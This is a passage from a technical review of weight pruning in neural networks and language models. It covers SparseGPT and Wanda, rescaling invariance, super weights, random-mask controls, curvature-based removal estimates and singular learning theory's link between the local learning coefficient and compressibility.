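Suppose a neuron adds two inputs with weights of 1 and 1, and H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, so the inputs are strongly correlated. Removing the first weight without adjusting the second gives a squared error of 1. The formula raises the second weight to 1.8, which reduces the error to 0.36 because the second input can partly replace the first.

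Doing this exactly for every row would be too slow for a large model. SparseGPT moves through the columns of the weight matrix from left to right, choosing which weights to remove in blocks of 128 columns and adjusting only the weights further right. A later variant, *ROSE* (2026), changes that order.

Because of these adjustments, SparseGPT measures whether a good sparse network exists near the dense one. The adjustments make little difference when the rule already removes suitable weights. On LLaMA-7B, SparseGPT reached a perplexity of 7.22, compared with 7.26 for Wanda. They matter more after a weaker rule such as magnitude pruning, where Sun and colleagues applied a similar adjustment and reduced perplexity from about 17 to 12.56 with the same weights missing. All three rules are still common baselines, for example in *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical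 Correction* (2026).

### Removing neurons, heads and layers

An experimenter can remove a neuron by zeroing all of its outgoing weights, or an attention head by zeroing the part of the output matrix that multiplies that head's output. Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total, so removing a layer means passing the total on unchanged. Each removal tests whether the model's outputs depend on the removed component.

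Zeroing a neuron removes its average contribution as well as its response to the input. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 5 and always stays between 4.9 and 5.1. The activation carries very little information about the input, but zeroing it could still do a lot of damage because later layers have adapted to receiving about 5. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) instead replaces a neuron with a constant c. The next layer can absorb this constant into its bias, the fixed number it adds to each output, so the network becomes smaller.

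If the neuron feeds directly into the logits, the best constant is its mean activation, and the expected squared change in the logits is

Var(a_j) · ‖W_{:,j}‖²

where a_j is the activation and W_{:,j} holds its outgoing weights. Zeroing replaces the variance with the average squared activation, which in this example is more than 2,500 times as large. A neuron can therefore look essential under zeroing and irrelevant under mean replacement, so a report of neuron pruning should specify which one it used.

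### The rescaling problem

A tiny network with two weights, u and v, computes v·relu(u·x), where relu(t) is t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. With u = 0.1 and v = 10, an input of 3 becomes 0.3 and then 3. With u = 1 and v = 1, it stays 3 at both steps. The two versions give the same output for every input.

If we remove every weight with an absolute value below 0.5, the version with weights 0.1 and 10 loses u, and its output becomes zero for every input. The version with weights 1 and 1 keeps both weights, so its output doesn't change. Magnitude pruning makes the first version look fragile and the second robust, although they computed the same function before pruning.

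The same thing can happen in any ReLU network, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the function unchanged. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) note this in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* and propose ranking weights using products along paths through the network. Here, that product is 1 in both versions.

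Random zeroing doesn't have this problem. Let m₁ and m₂ be 1 if the mask keeps u and v respectively, and 0 if it removes them. The pruned network computes

m₂v · relu(m₁u·x) = m₁m₂ · v·relu(u·x)

Any given mask therefore has the same effect on both versions. If each weight has a 50 percent chance of removal, both versions keep their output one time in four and lose it otherwise. Magnitude pruning fails here because rescaling changes which mask it selects. Random pruning avoids this problem because it selects masks without using the weights' values.

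Wanda's usual version also avoids the problem in ReLU networks. Rescaling a neuron multiplies all its incoming weights by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. For its outgoing weights, the change in input norm cancels the change in weight. But if all the weights in a layer are ranked together, the problem returns, because rescaling can change how the incoming weights of different neurons rank against each other.

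Rules for removing whole neurons can fail in the same way. Asiaee rescaled neurons by factors between 0.01 and 100 without changing the network's function. Keeping the neurons with the highest activation variance then produced almost unrelated sets. Their overlap, as a share of the neurons in either set, was 0.35, compared with about a third expected by chance. The formula for logit change above produced identical sets every time.

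Extreme cases are probably rare among networks trained with weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights. That sum is 100.01 for weights of 0.1 and 10, but 2 for weights of 1 and 1. The problem is more serious when comparing networks trained with different settings, because the settings may have changed the scale of the weights without changing how much the function depends on those weights.

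### Measuring a full curve

A single sparsity level gives one point on a curve. To measure the whole curve for random pruning:

1. Decide which layers to prune. Frantar and Alistarh, like Sun and colleagues, prune all linear layers except the input embeddings and the final layer that produces the logits.
2. Give every weight in the chosen layers a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Pick a sparsity s. Starting from the dense weights, zero every weight whose random number is below s.
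4. Compute the average divergence from the dense model on the test text, using teacher forcing.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a range of sparsities, such as 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, keeping the same random numbers.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new random numbers, ideally for 20 or more seeds.
7. Plot divergence against sparsity, with a thin line for each seed and a thick line for the median.

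If the random numbers stay fixed as sparsity rises, each mask contains the previous one, so each thin line shows one network as it loses more weights. Magnitude pruning uses a ranking instead of random numbers, so it has only one mask per sparsity. Wanda and SparseGPT need several samples of calibration text instead of several mask seeds.

### Three scores for one curve

Researchers often reduce a curve to a single number: the divergence at a fixed sparsity, the area under the curve, or the largest sparsity at which divergence stays within a tolerance. These can disagree. Suppose two networks have the following KL divergences, in nats per token:

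| Sparsity | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Network B | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Network A barely changes until 40 percent and then collapses. Network B deteriorates steadily. Joining the points with straight lines to compute the area gives these scores:

| Score | Network A | Network B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
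| Divergence at 60% sparsity | 1.00 | 0.30 | B |
| Area from 0 to 80% sparsity | 0.512 | 0.168 | B |
| Largest tested sparsity with divergence of at most 0.1 | 40% | 20% | A |

Changing the settings reverses every row. At 40 percent sparsity, A has the lower divergence, and it also has the smaller area if the curve stops there (0.007 against 0.032). With a tolerance of 0.4 nats instead of 0.1, B reaches 60 percent sparsity and A still reaches only 40. So the choice of score matters less than which part of the curve it covers. It's best to fix the settings before measuring and to publish the curve with the score.

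Divergence at a fixed sparsity is useful when the pruned model has to be a particular size. The largest tolerable sparsity better shows how many weights a network can lose, and Kuhn and colleagues define prunability as its complement, computed from training loss. The largest tolerable sparsity can be very sensitive to the chosen tolerance if the curve is nearly flat near that tolerance. The area uses the whole curve, but with KL divergence it may mostly reflect how badly the network fails after it has collapsed. Sparsities from 60 to 80 percent account for 78 percent of A's area. Using total variation, which cannot exceed 1, limits this effect.

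The removal rule can also reverse the ranking of two models. Frantar and Alistarh pruned two language models of similar size, OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B. With magnitude pruning, OPT tolerated about 10 percent sparsity before serious damage and BLOOM about 30 percent. With SparseGPT, OPT reached about 60 percent and BLOOM about 50 percent. These figures are approximate and were not measured at one exact tolerance, but they are a good reason to name the removal rule when calling either model "more robust to pruning."

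### When a few weights dominate the result

All of these scores are hard to interpret if a network depends heavily on one weight, as some language models do. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight in LLaMA-7B to zero. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of encyclopaedia articles, rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1 to 35.1 percent. When they kept that weight and removed 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger, perplexity rose only to 6.08.

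Yu and colleagues call this a super weight. To find one, they run a single prompt and look for a very large spike in one input and one output of a layer's down projection, the matrix that writes an MLP layer's result back to the hidden state. The super weight is the weight connecting that input to that output. They zero it and repeat the search until the large spikes are mostly gone. They found at most six super weights in any model they examined.

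The super weight helps create a huge activation that persists through the later layers. Removing the weight shifts the output distribution toward very common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent, while the pruned model's top token is "the", at 9 percent. Restoring the activation by hand recovers only about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also have other effects.

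Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions listed by Yu and colleagues. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. In the 7-billion-parameter version, perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, while accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. Nine positions in the smaller model produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples they tried, so super weights are unlikely to be an artifact of one prompt.

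In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. This mainly shows that size is a poor way to find super weights, though they take it as evidence that the phenomenon isn't universal. One of the five, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has a small critical group of neurons. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) raised its perplexity from 12.4 to 401 by zeroing 11 of them.

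Qin and colleagues found such groups in all 21 models they tested, with between 3 and 45 neurons each. The neurons in a group can compensate for one another, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, removing all four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to about 1.6 million, but removing any three left it below 25. Something similar seems to happen in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports large declines in output quality after pruning a very small number of experts.

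### What this does to averages over random masks

The rise in LLaMA-7B's perplexity is equivalent to about 5.4 nats of extra loss per token. Suppose, for simplicity, that removing the super weight always adds 5.4 nats and removing other weights adds nothing. At 1 percent sparsity, one random mask in a hundred removes the super weight, so the true average over masks is 0.054 nats, even though each individual mask adds either 0 or 5.4. An experimenter who tries five masks has a 95 percent chance of missing the super weight every time and measuring zero. If one of the five does remove it, the measured average is about 1.1 nats, roughly 20 times the true average.

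Averaging can also hide whether the damage is gradual or sudden. In this simplified case, each seed's curve stays flat and then jumps at a random sparsity. The average over many seeds is a straight line, which looks like gradual decline even though each copy of the network declines suddenly.

Random masking can easily miss groups of neurons that cause failure only when all of them are missing. A mask that removes 10 percent of neurons at random has a one in 10,000 chance of removing every member of a critical group of four. If a model instead had six weights that were each fatal alone, a random mask with 10 percent sparsity would remove at least one of them 47 percent of the time. When Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 random neurons in 70-billion-parameter models, perplexity averaged over ten trials rose only gradually. Random samples that small would almost never contain a whole group,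 so this result isn't evidence against critical groups.

It therefore helps to report the median, the range and the share of random masks that cause collapse, as well as the mean. If the super weights' positions are known, a second set of random masks should leave those weights in place. Magnitude pruning and Wanda will usually keep a super weight because it is large and receives a large input. Without the second set, an experimenter might attribute the whole gap between random and magnitude pruning to thousands of small weights when one large weight causes much of it.

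### Controls

Two masks with the same sparsity can change the network's weights by different amounts. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, removing half of them at random cuts the sum of squared weights by half, while removing the half with the smallest magnitudes cuts it by only about 7 percent. Magnitude pruning might do less damage simply because it changes the weights less.

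Adding random noise of equal size can test this. For each layer, the experimenter draws a random number for every weight, scales these numbers so that their sum of squares equals that of the removed weights, and adds them to the dense weights. If noise and pruning cause similar divergence, the network probably tolerates small changes in general. If pruning causes much less divergence than noise, the removed weights mattered unusually little for their size.

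Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, applied both pruning and noise to small networks, but did not match the sizes of the two changes. Some networks were trained to tell 0 from 7, an easy task, and others to tell 7 from 9, a harder one. The networks for the harder task lost accuracy faster under both smallest-first pruning and noise, so the difference between the tasks was not specific to zeroing weights.

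However, adding noise brings back the rescaling problem. Adding 0.1 to u doubles the output of the network with weights 0.1 and 10 but raises the output of the network with weights 1 and 1 by 10 percent. Making the noise proportional to each weight's size avoids this. If the noise has a standard deviation of √s times the weight's size, the expected squared change in the weight is the same as under random pruning at sparsity s.

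Random masks should also match the sparsity of each layer. If global magnitude pruning removes 80 percent of the weights in one layer and 20 percent in another, the random masks should remove the same percentages from those layers. Otherwise, the comparison can't separate the effect of which weights were removed from the effect of how many were removed from each layer. The choice of layers can matter a lot. When Frantar and Alistarh pruned only two thirds of the layers in OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, leaving the last third unpruned preserved the most accuracy.

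The calibration text for Wanda and SparseGPT should come from a different source than the test text. If both use the same passages, the pruning method can keep the weights that matter for those passages, which makes the network look more robust to pruning than it is on other text. The original experiments for both methods calibrated on 128 segments of general web text and tested on WikiText and other datasets.

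The choice of calibration sample also adds random variation. Frantar and Alistarh repeated one SparseGPT run with five samples and obtained a perplexity of 13.52 with a standard deviation of 0.075. Wanda's perplexity varied more in a test reported in *ACE* (2025), at 7.89, 8.19 and 7.76 for three samples. A perplexity difference of 0.2 between two networks would mean little in that setting.

Results from random masks can vary much more, especially when the masks remove large components. *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning SparseMixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) describes removing a random quarter of the experts from two models. In a Qwen model, one seed gave an average benchmark score of 0.669, slightly better than the 0.662 from the paper's own method, but the mean over seeds was 0.645 and the worst seed scored 0.604. In a DeepSeek model, perplexity ranged from 10.7 to 31.6 depending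 on the seed.

To compare tasks or training methods, researchers need several trained networks of each kind, because networks trained the same way from different random starts might respond differently to pruning. Testing more masks on one network only shows how that network responds. Sulyok and colleagues averaged their pruning curves over 32 networks, and Jankowski and colleagues trained from 100 random starts and reported medians and interquartile ranges.

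## Estimating the effect of removal from curvature

An experimenter can learn what a weight does by removing it and running the network again. Testing every weight in a billion-weight model would take a billion runs, and testing every pair would take about half a billion times as many. A faster method is to measure curvature, which is how sharply the loss or the output distribution bends as the dense model's weights move slightly, and then extrapolate to the point where a weight reaches zero.

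### Optimal Brain Damage

Let L(w) be the training loss and Δw the change that pruning makes to the weights. A Taylor expansion around the dense model gives

L(w + Δw) − L(w) = gᵀΔw + ½ ΔwᵀHΔw + higher-order terms

The gradient g contains the slope of the loss along each weight. The Hessian H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its diagonal entry H_kk measures how sharply the loss curves when only weight k changes, and its off-diagonal entry H_jk measures how the slope along weight k changes as weight j changes.

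Le Cun and colleagues made three simplifications. They assumed that training had converged, so the gradient is zero. They treated the loss as quadratic, which removes the higher-order terms, and they ignored interactions between weights, which removes the off-diagonal entries. Removing weight k changes it by −w_k, so its saliency is

s_k = ½ H_kk w_k²

A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 400 has a saliency of 2, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 2 has a saliency of 1. Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight, and Optimal Brain Damage would remove the second.

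One extra backward pass through the network gives all the diagonal entries and takes about as much computation as the gradient. The digit-recognition network that Le Cun and colleagues pruned had about 2,600 adjustable weights, so its full Hessian would have had around 6.5 million entries.

Optimal Brain Damage tested the estimate by deleting weights in order of increasing saliency, without retraining, and comparing the error predicted by summing their saliencies with the actual training error. The two agreed well until about 800 weights, or 30 percent, had been deleted. After that, the training error was higher than predicted. The paper attributes this to interactions between weights, which matter more as more weights are deleted, and to higher-order terms, which matter more when the deleted weights are larger.

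### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork kept the off-diagonal entries and let the surviving weights move. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, looks for the change Δw that minimises ½ ΔwᵀHΔw while setting weight k to zero. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier gives the best adjustment and its cost:

Δw = −(w_k / [H⁻¹]_kk) · H⁻¹_{:,k}

s_k = w_k² / (2[H⁻¹]_kk)

SparseGPT's formulas have the same form, but use the curvature of one layer's output error instead of the whole network's loss.

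Hassibi and Stork demonstrated the difference on a nine-weight network trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each chose a different weight to remove. Retraining could not bring the error back to zero after either of the first two removals. Optimal Brain Surgeon removed its chosen weight, adjusted the rest and kept the error at zero. On three small logic benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of networks with 58, 39 and 39 weights using 14, 15 and 4. In every problem Hassibi and Stork examined, many off-diagonal entries of the Hessian were as large as the diagonal ones.

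Optimal Brain Surgeon, like SparseGPT, partly repairs the network by adjusting the remaining weights, so a low saliency may only mean that those weights can compensate for the removed one. To estimate robustness without repair, an experimenter should use the saliency from Optimal Brain Damage, preferably adding back the interactions between weights that it ignores.

Neither the Hessian nor its inverse fits in memory for a large model. A network with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so any method at that scale has to approximate the matrix. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023) applies the same quadratic expansion to language models.

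### Why KL divergence has no first-order term

The same expansion works for the KL divergence between the dense and pruned models. At Δw = 0 the two models are identical and the divergence is zero. It can't be negative, so this is its minimum, and its slope there must be zero. The algebra confirms this. On any one input, the gradient of the divergence is

−Σ_y p(y) ∇log p(y) = −Σ_y ∇p(y) = −∇ Σ_y p(y) = 0

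because the probabilities always sum to 1. The second derivative is the Fisher information,

F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

where the average runs over inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the dense model's own predictions. This leaves

KL ≈ ½ ΔwᵀFΔw

Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018) derive this result in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning* for a mask that switches off parts of a network. It also follows from the earlier variance formula. For small changes in the weights, the logit shift is approximately JΔw, where J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The variance of JΔw under the dense probabilities, averaged over inputs, is exactly ΔwᵀFΔw. The Fisher estimate also assumes that the logits change linearly with the weights, so it can fail even when the variance formula is accurate.

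### KL divergence and training loss

The Fisher estimate needs no labels. It also doesn't need a converged network, because the slope of the KL divergence is zero at the dense weights however badly the network was trained. The slope of the training loss, by contrast, is zero only at a stationary point, such as a minimum, and many networks never reach one because engineers stop training early to prevent overfitting.

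Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a dog probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and pruning changes them to 0.6 and 0.4. The loss on this picture falls by 1.39 nats, but the KL divergence rises from zero to 0.23 nats. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the change in loss weights the log-ratio of old to new probabilities by the correct labels, while the KL divergence weights it by the dense model's predictions.

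The change in training loss and the KL divergence to the dense model are easy to confuse in practice. According to *EigenDamage* (2019), their curvatures coincide when the network fits its data so well that the loss has no slope with respect to the outputs. The Hessian then reduces to the Gauss-Newton matrix, which for a softmax classifier equals the Fisher information. Programmers usually substitute the Gauss-Newton matrix even when this condition doesn't hold, because it is easier to compute and never gives a negative curvature. Laurent and colleagues note that Optimal Brain Damage with this substitution, and with the gradient dropped, estimates the KL divergence rather than the change in training loss.

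The opposite confusion also occurs. Theis and colleagues estimate the cost of removing weight k as

s_k = (w_k² / 2N) Σ_n g_nk²

where g_nk is the gradient of the loss on example n with respect to that weight. They compute these gradients with the real labels, which makes this the "empirical" Fisher information. It matches the true one if the model's predictions match the frequencies in the data. An overconfident or memorising network can break that condition. Suppose a two-class network has a single logit that rises one-for-one with some weight, and it gives the correct class a probability of 99 percent on every training example. The empirical Fisher information for that weight is 0.01², or 0.0001, while the true value is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. The empirical version understates the KL divergence by a factor of 99. Drawing each label at random from the model's own predictions before computing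 the gradient fixes this, and makes the estimate label-free again.

### Two weights that are safe to remove separately

A yes-or-no classifier computes the logit z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and gives "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both weights are 0.5 and both inputs are 1, so the logit is 1 and the probability is 0.731. All four entries of F are 0.731 × 0.269, or 0.197. Suppose we tolerate a KL divergence of up to 0.05 nats.

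| Removed | Estimate from diagonal only | Estimate from full F | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| w₂ | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| Both | 0.049 | 0.098 | 0.111 |

Either weight can be removed alone without exceeding the tolerance. The sum of the two separate estimates is also roughly within the tolerance, but the actual divergence from removing both weights is more than twice the tolerance. The sum omits the cross term F₁₂w₁w₂, which adds 0.049 nats because both removals shift the logit in the same direction and divergence grows with the square of the total shift.

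Interactions can also reduce the damage. If the weights were 0.5 and −0.5, they would cancel. Removing either one alone would do about 0.03 nats of damage, but removing both would do none.

This formula limits how much interactions between weights can add to the divergence. Because F never gives a negative divergence, if removing each of k weights alone produces the same divergence, removing them all together produces at most k² times that amount. This can still be large when k is large. If removing each of 100 weights alone produces a divergence of 0.0001 nats, removing all of them could produce 1 nat, while the diagonal estimate would be 0.01 nats.

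But the curvature formula cannot represent a perfect backup, where one weight fully compensates for the loss of another. Suppose the logit is z = 4(w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂) and both weights are 1. Removing either weight leaves the logit at 4, but removing both takes it to zero, which gives a KL divergence of 0.60 nats. At the dense weights, the derivative of the logit with respect to each weight is zero, so every entry of F is zero and so is the estimate for the pair. This example is artificial, but the backup heads in GPT-2 small behave somewhat like it. The estimate can fail even when only a few weights are removed. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which uses pruning to analyse language models, notes that sparsity limits how many weights change but doesn't guarantee that the higher-order terms are small.

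### Tests on image networks

Theis and colleagues tested their score on a network that predicts where people will look in a picture. They removed feature maps (the channels of an image network) ten at a time, recomputing the scores each time and leaving the other weights fixed. Choosing maps by this score preserved performance much better than removing those with the lowest average activity or the smallest weights. One reason is that the score avoids the rescaling problem, since multiplying a weight by λ divides its gradient by λ, leaving their product unchanged. This test shows that the score ranks feature maps sensibly, but the researchers did not check whether the increases in loss it predicted were accurate.

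Laurent and colleagues studied step size more closely. They pruned 98.85 percent of the weights of a small digit classifier and 95.6 percent of the weights of two larger image classifiers, VGG11 and an 18-layer residual network, using five random seeds. When they used Optimal Brain Damage to remove all the weights in one step, the loss diverged on every seed. Removing them over up to 140 steps, and recomputing the saliencies before each step, worked far better. The table gives their best change in training loss at 140 steps, before any retraining.

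| Rule | Digit classifier | VGG11 | Residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2.02 | 1.84 | 2.23 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 1.83 | 0.89 | 1.95 |
| Gradient only | 1.17 | 0.90 | 1.36 |
| Gradient and curvature | 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.22 |

Smaller steps help because the error of a quadratic estimate grows with roughly the cube of the step's length. Asiaee proves a bound of this form for replacing a neuron's activation with a constant, so halving the step's length cuts the bound to an eighth. Pruning gradually gains less than this because each step removes different weights, so the squared lengths of the steps add up to the squared length of the whole change. With 140 equal steps, each is about a twelfth as long as the single jump, and the 140 error bounds add up to about a twelfth of the original bound.

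The table also shows that including the gradient usually helped. Theis and colleagues found the opposite and left it out. It's hard to tell why they disagree, because the two groups pruned different things in different networks. But after the first step, Laurent and colleagues' networks were no longer at a minimum of the training loss, so the gradient mattered even if it was negligible at the start.

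KL divergence has a similar complication because its slope is zero only at the dense weights. If an experimenter recomputes F after removing some weights, the new estimate measures divergence from the latest pruned model. Adding these estimates doesn't generally give the divergence from the dense model, because KL divergence grows with the square of small changes.

These estimates are much less useful when the network is retrained after pruning. Across all their runs, Laurent and colleagues found that the change in loss right after pruning correlated only weakly with the validation error after retraining, with rank correlations of 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for the residual network. The correlation was stronger for the digit classifier, at 0.67.

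### Tests on language models

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, measured interactions directly. They divided four language models into groups of two layers, then ran the models with every combination of up to six groups removed (up to four in the largest model). Without interactions, removing several groups would increase the loss by the sum of the increases from removing each group alone. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average discrepancy from this sum grew from 21 percent of the loss increase with two groups missing to 50 percent with six. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, it grew from 7 to 25 percent. Removing two nearby groups usually increased the loss by more than the sum.

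A quadratic estimate can include interactions between pairs of components but not among three or more. When three groups were removed, interactions between pairs accounted for 52 to 76 percent of the discrepancy. When larger removals were predicted from single groups and pairs, the combinations that looked best were 189 to 226,000 times worse than the real optimum. Removing any one of a few critical groups ruins the model, so removing a second adds little damage. The pairwise sum therefore wrongly subtracts a large amount from the predicted damage for every pair of critical groups.

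Su and colleagues had more success using curvature to rank candidates. They replaced each block of adjacent layers with a linear map fitted to imitate it. For each token t, they took the error δ_t that the replacement causes in the hidden state and the gradient g_t of the loss with respect to that hidden state, and scored the block by Σ_t (g_t · δ_t)². This is an approximate Fisher estimate, and it needs one forward and one backward pass through the dense model. Its rank correlation with the actual loss increase was between 0.53 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with −0.21 to 0.36 for a common score based on the similarity between a block's input and output.

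When they removed 12 of Llama's 32 layers, though, removing the block with the best Fisher score gave a perplexity of 95.9, while a search that ran the candidate models reached 34.4. Part of the gap arose because the search could remove layers from several places, while the score compared only single blocks. These results also include a repair, which shrinks the change the estimate has to predict, so they probably make the estimate look more accurate than it would be for plain removal.

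Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, tried to estimate the interactions between layers without storing the whole Fisher matrix. On a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian, their approximation explained at most 42 percent of the variation in its entries. They then compressed one or two types of layer at a time in four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, either zeroing half the weights or storing them in four bits. They measured the excess damage as the rise in perplexity from compressing both types together minus the sum of the rises from compressing each alone. Among pairs of an attention layer type and an MLP layer type, the excess was largest for those with the highest estimated interactions. These pairs involved the value projection, the matrix that determines what information an attention head passes on.

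The output projection, which writes an attention head's result to the hidden state, was an exception. Its estimated curvature was low in every model, but compressing it together with an MLP layer noticeably damaged the model. Yusupov and colleagues suspect that removing half the weights is too large a change for a local estimate, because it disturbs a few unusually large hidden features that later layers rely on. This explanation seems plausible given how much some models depend on a super weight, but they have not tested it.

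An experimenter therefore can't judge from sparsity alone whether the curvature estimate is accurate. The estimate stayed accurate after the removal of 30 percent of the digit reader's weights because those weights had the lowest saliencies, but it might fail after the removal of a single super weight. A better check is to compare the estimate with the actual divergence for a few masks at the sparsity of interest. Felicio found that second-order behaviour lasts up to about 0.25 nats, which is a reasonable guide to where the estimate may start to fail.

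### When many weight settings give the same function

Curvature has a more serious problem in networks where different weight settings compute the same function, such as v·relu(u·x) from the rescaling example. At u = 1 and v = 1, raising u slightly and lowering v by the same amount leaves their product unchanged to first order, so the Fisher information in that direction is zero. The quadratic estimate therefore predicts no change anywhere along that straight line, but at u = 2 and v = 0 the output is zero for every input. The estimate fails because the weight settings that preserve the function form a curve, and curvature at one point gives only the direction of that curve at that point.

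Zero curvature at a point also doesn't determine how far a weight can move before the loss exceeds a small tolerance. The losses w⁴ and 0 both have a second derivative of zero at w = 0, but the weight can move only a little under w⁴ and any distance under the constant loss.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for such models, measures volume instead. It considers all weight settings near the trained network w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*, and asks how quickly their volume V(ε) shrinks as ε approaches zero. The answer has the form

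V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which has a much weaker effect. With one weight and a loss of w², cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the allowed range tenfold, so λ is ½. With a loss of w⁴, the range shrinks only about threefold, so λ is ¼. With a flat loss, the range doesn't shrink at all, so λ is 0. A lower coefficient means more weight settings are nearly equivalent, so specifying the network takes less precision.

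If a model has d weights and the loss curves upward in every direction, λ is d/2. The size of the curvatures affects only the constant c. Neural networks have many flat and nearly flat directions, so λ can be far below d/2.

### From volume to description length

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this coefficient to the number of bits needed to describe a network. They imagine a sender who first transmits a description of a trained model and then transmits data, using shorter codes for outcomes that the model considers likely. The argument has four steps:

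1. Give each model a code whose length is minus the logarithm of the share of weight space that produces nearly the same distribution. A model that occupies 1/1,024 of the space then takes 10 bits.
2. Choose the precision. Describing the model more finely costs bits but shortens the encoded data. With n data points, there is nothing to gain from precision much finer than a KL divergence of about 1/n.
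3. Put ε = a/n, for some constant a, into the volume formula. Minus its logarithm is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a constant.
4. Show that the remaining costs stay bounded as n grows.

The total excess over an ideal code that already knows the true distribution is therefore

R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

Ordinary curvature appears only in the bounded part. The theorem assumes independent data from a distribution that the network can represent exactly. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a severe assumption for language, but treating whole chunks of training text as data points makes it more reasonable.

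The step from this theorem to real compression is less rigorous. If quantization places the d weights on a grid with spacing h, each grid cell has a volume of about h^d. Requiring this volume to be no larger than V(ε) gives a minimum of roughly (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. This condition doesn't guarantee a small loss, because a cell can be small enough in volume but still extend outside a narrow valley.

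The argument fits pruning even less well. Quantization moves each weight to a nearby value, while pruning moves it to zero, which may be far away. If a weight works equally well anywhere between 3 and 5, rounding it to the nearest whole number is harmless, but setting it to zero could badly degrade the network.

### The Pythia experiments

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on the Pythia language models, whose checkpoints (copies saved during training) are public. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable.

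The true coefficient of a large language model is unknown, so the researchers estimated it. Starting from a checkpoint, they updated the weights with noisy gradient steps, plus a pull back toward the starting point, and recorded how far the average loss rose. They multiplied that rise by a fixed constant to get the estimate. A larger rise means that fewer nearby weight settings are equivalent, and it gives a higher estimated coefficient.

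They measured compressibility by quantizing each checkpoint with fewer and fewer levels and recording the smallest number that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. For every model, the required number of levels rose linearly with the estimated coefficient over some range of checkpoints, with an R² of at least 0.98. Less compressible checkpoints had higher coefficients, as the theory predicts.

The fit is striking, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers excluded some checkpoints from the lines. The theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but in the results section they report a straight line for the number of levels itself. Both could look straight over a narrow enough range. A rise of 0.5 in the loss multiplies perplexity by 1.65, which is large for a theory about vanishingly small tolerances, although other tolerances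 gave similar curves.

The main difficulty is that both quantities mostly rise during training. Plotting the required number of levels against the training step gives similar curves, so the correlation within one model can't show that the coefficient adds much information beyond training time. Comparing equally trained models with different coefficients would be a better test.

The estimates are also uncertain. They depend on the sampling settings, and they are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues consider unrealistic. The researchers therefore compare checkpoints of one model under the same settings, where a consistent bias should matter less.

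Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly fell as the coefficient rose, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the trend flattened late in training. Checkpoints with higher coefficients generally tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. The pattern was less clear with noise of a fixed size, probably because the weights changed in size during training.

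The pruning result is much weaker than the quantization result. Urdshals and colleagues chose attention heads at random, set their weight matrices to zero and retrained the remaining weights for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate. They took the lowest training loss during retraining as the result. They did not correlate pruning tolerance with the coefficient because many of the curves of loss against the share of heads kept were too jagged.

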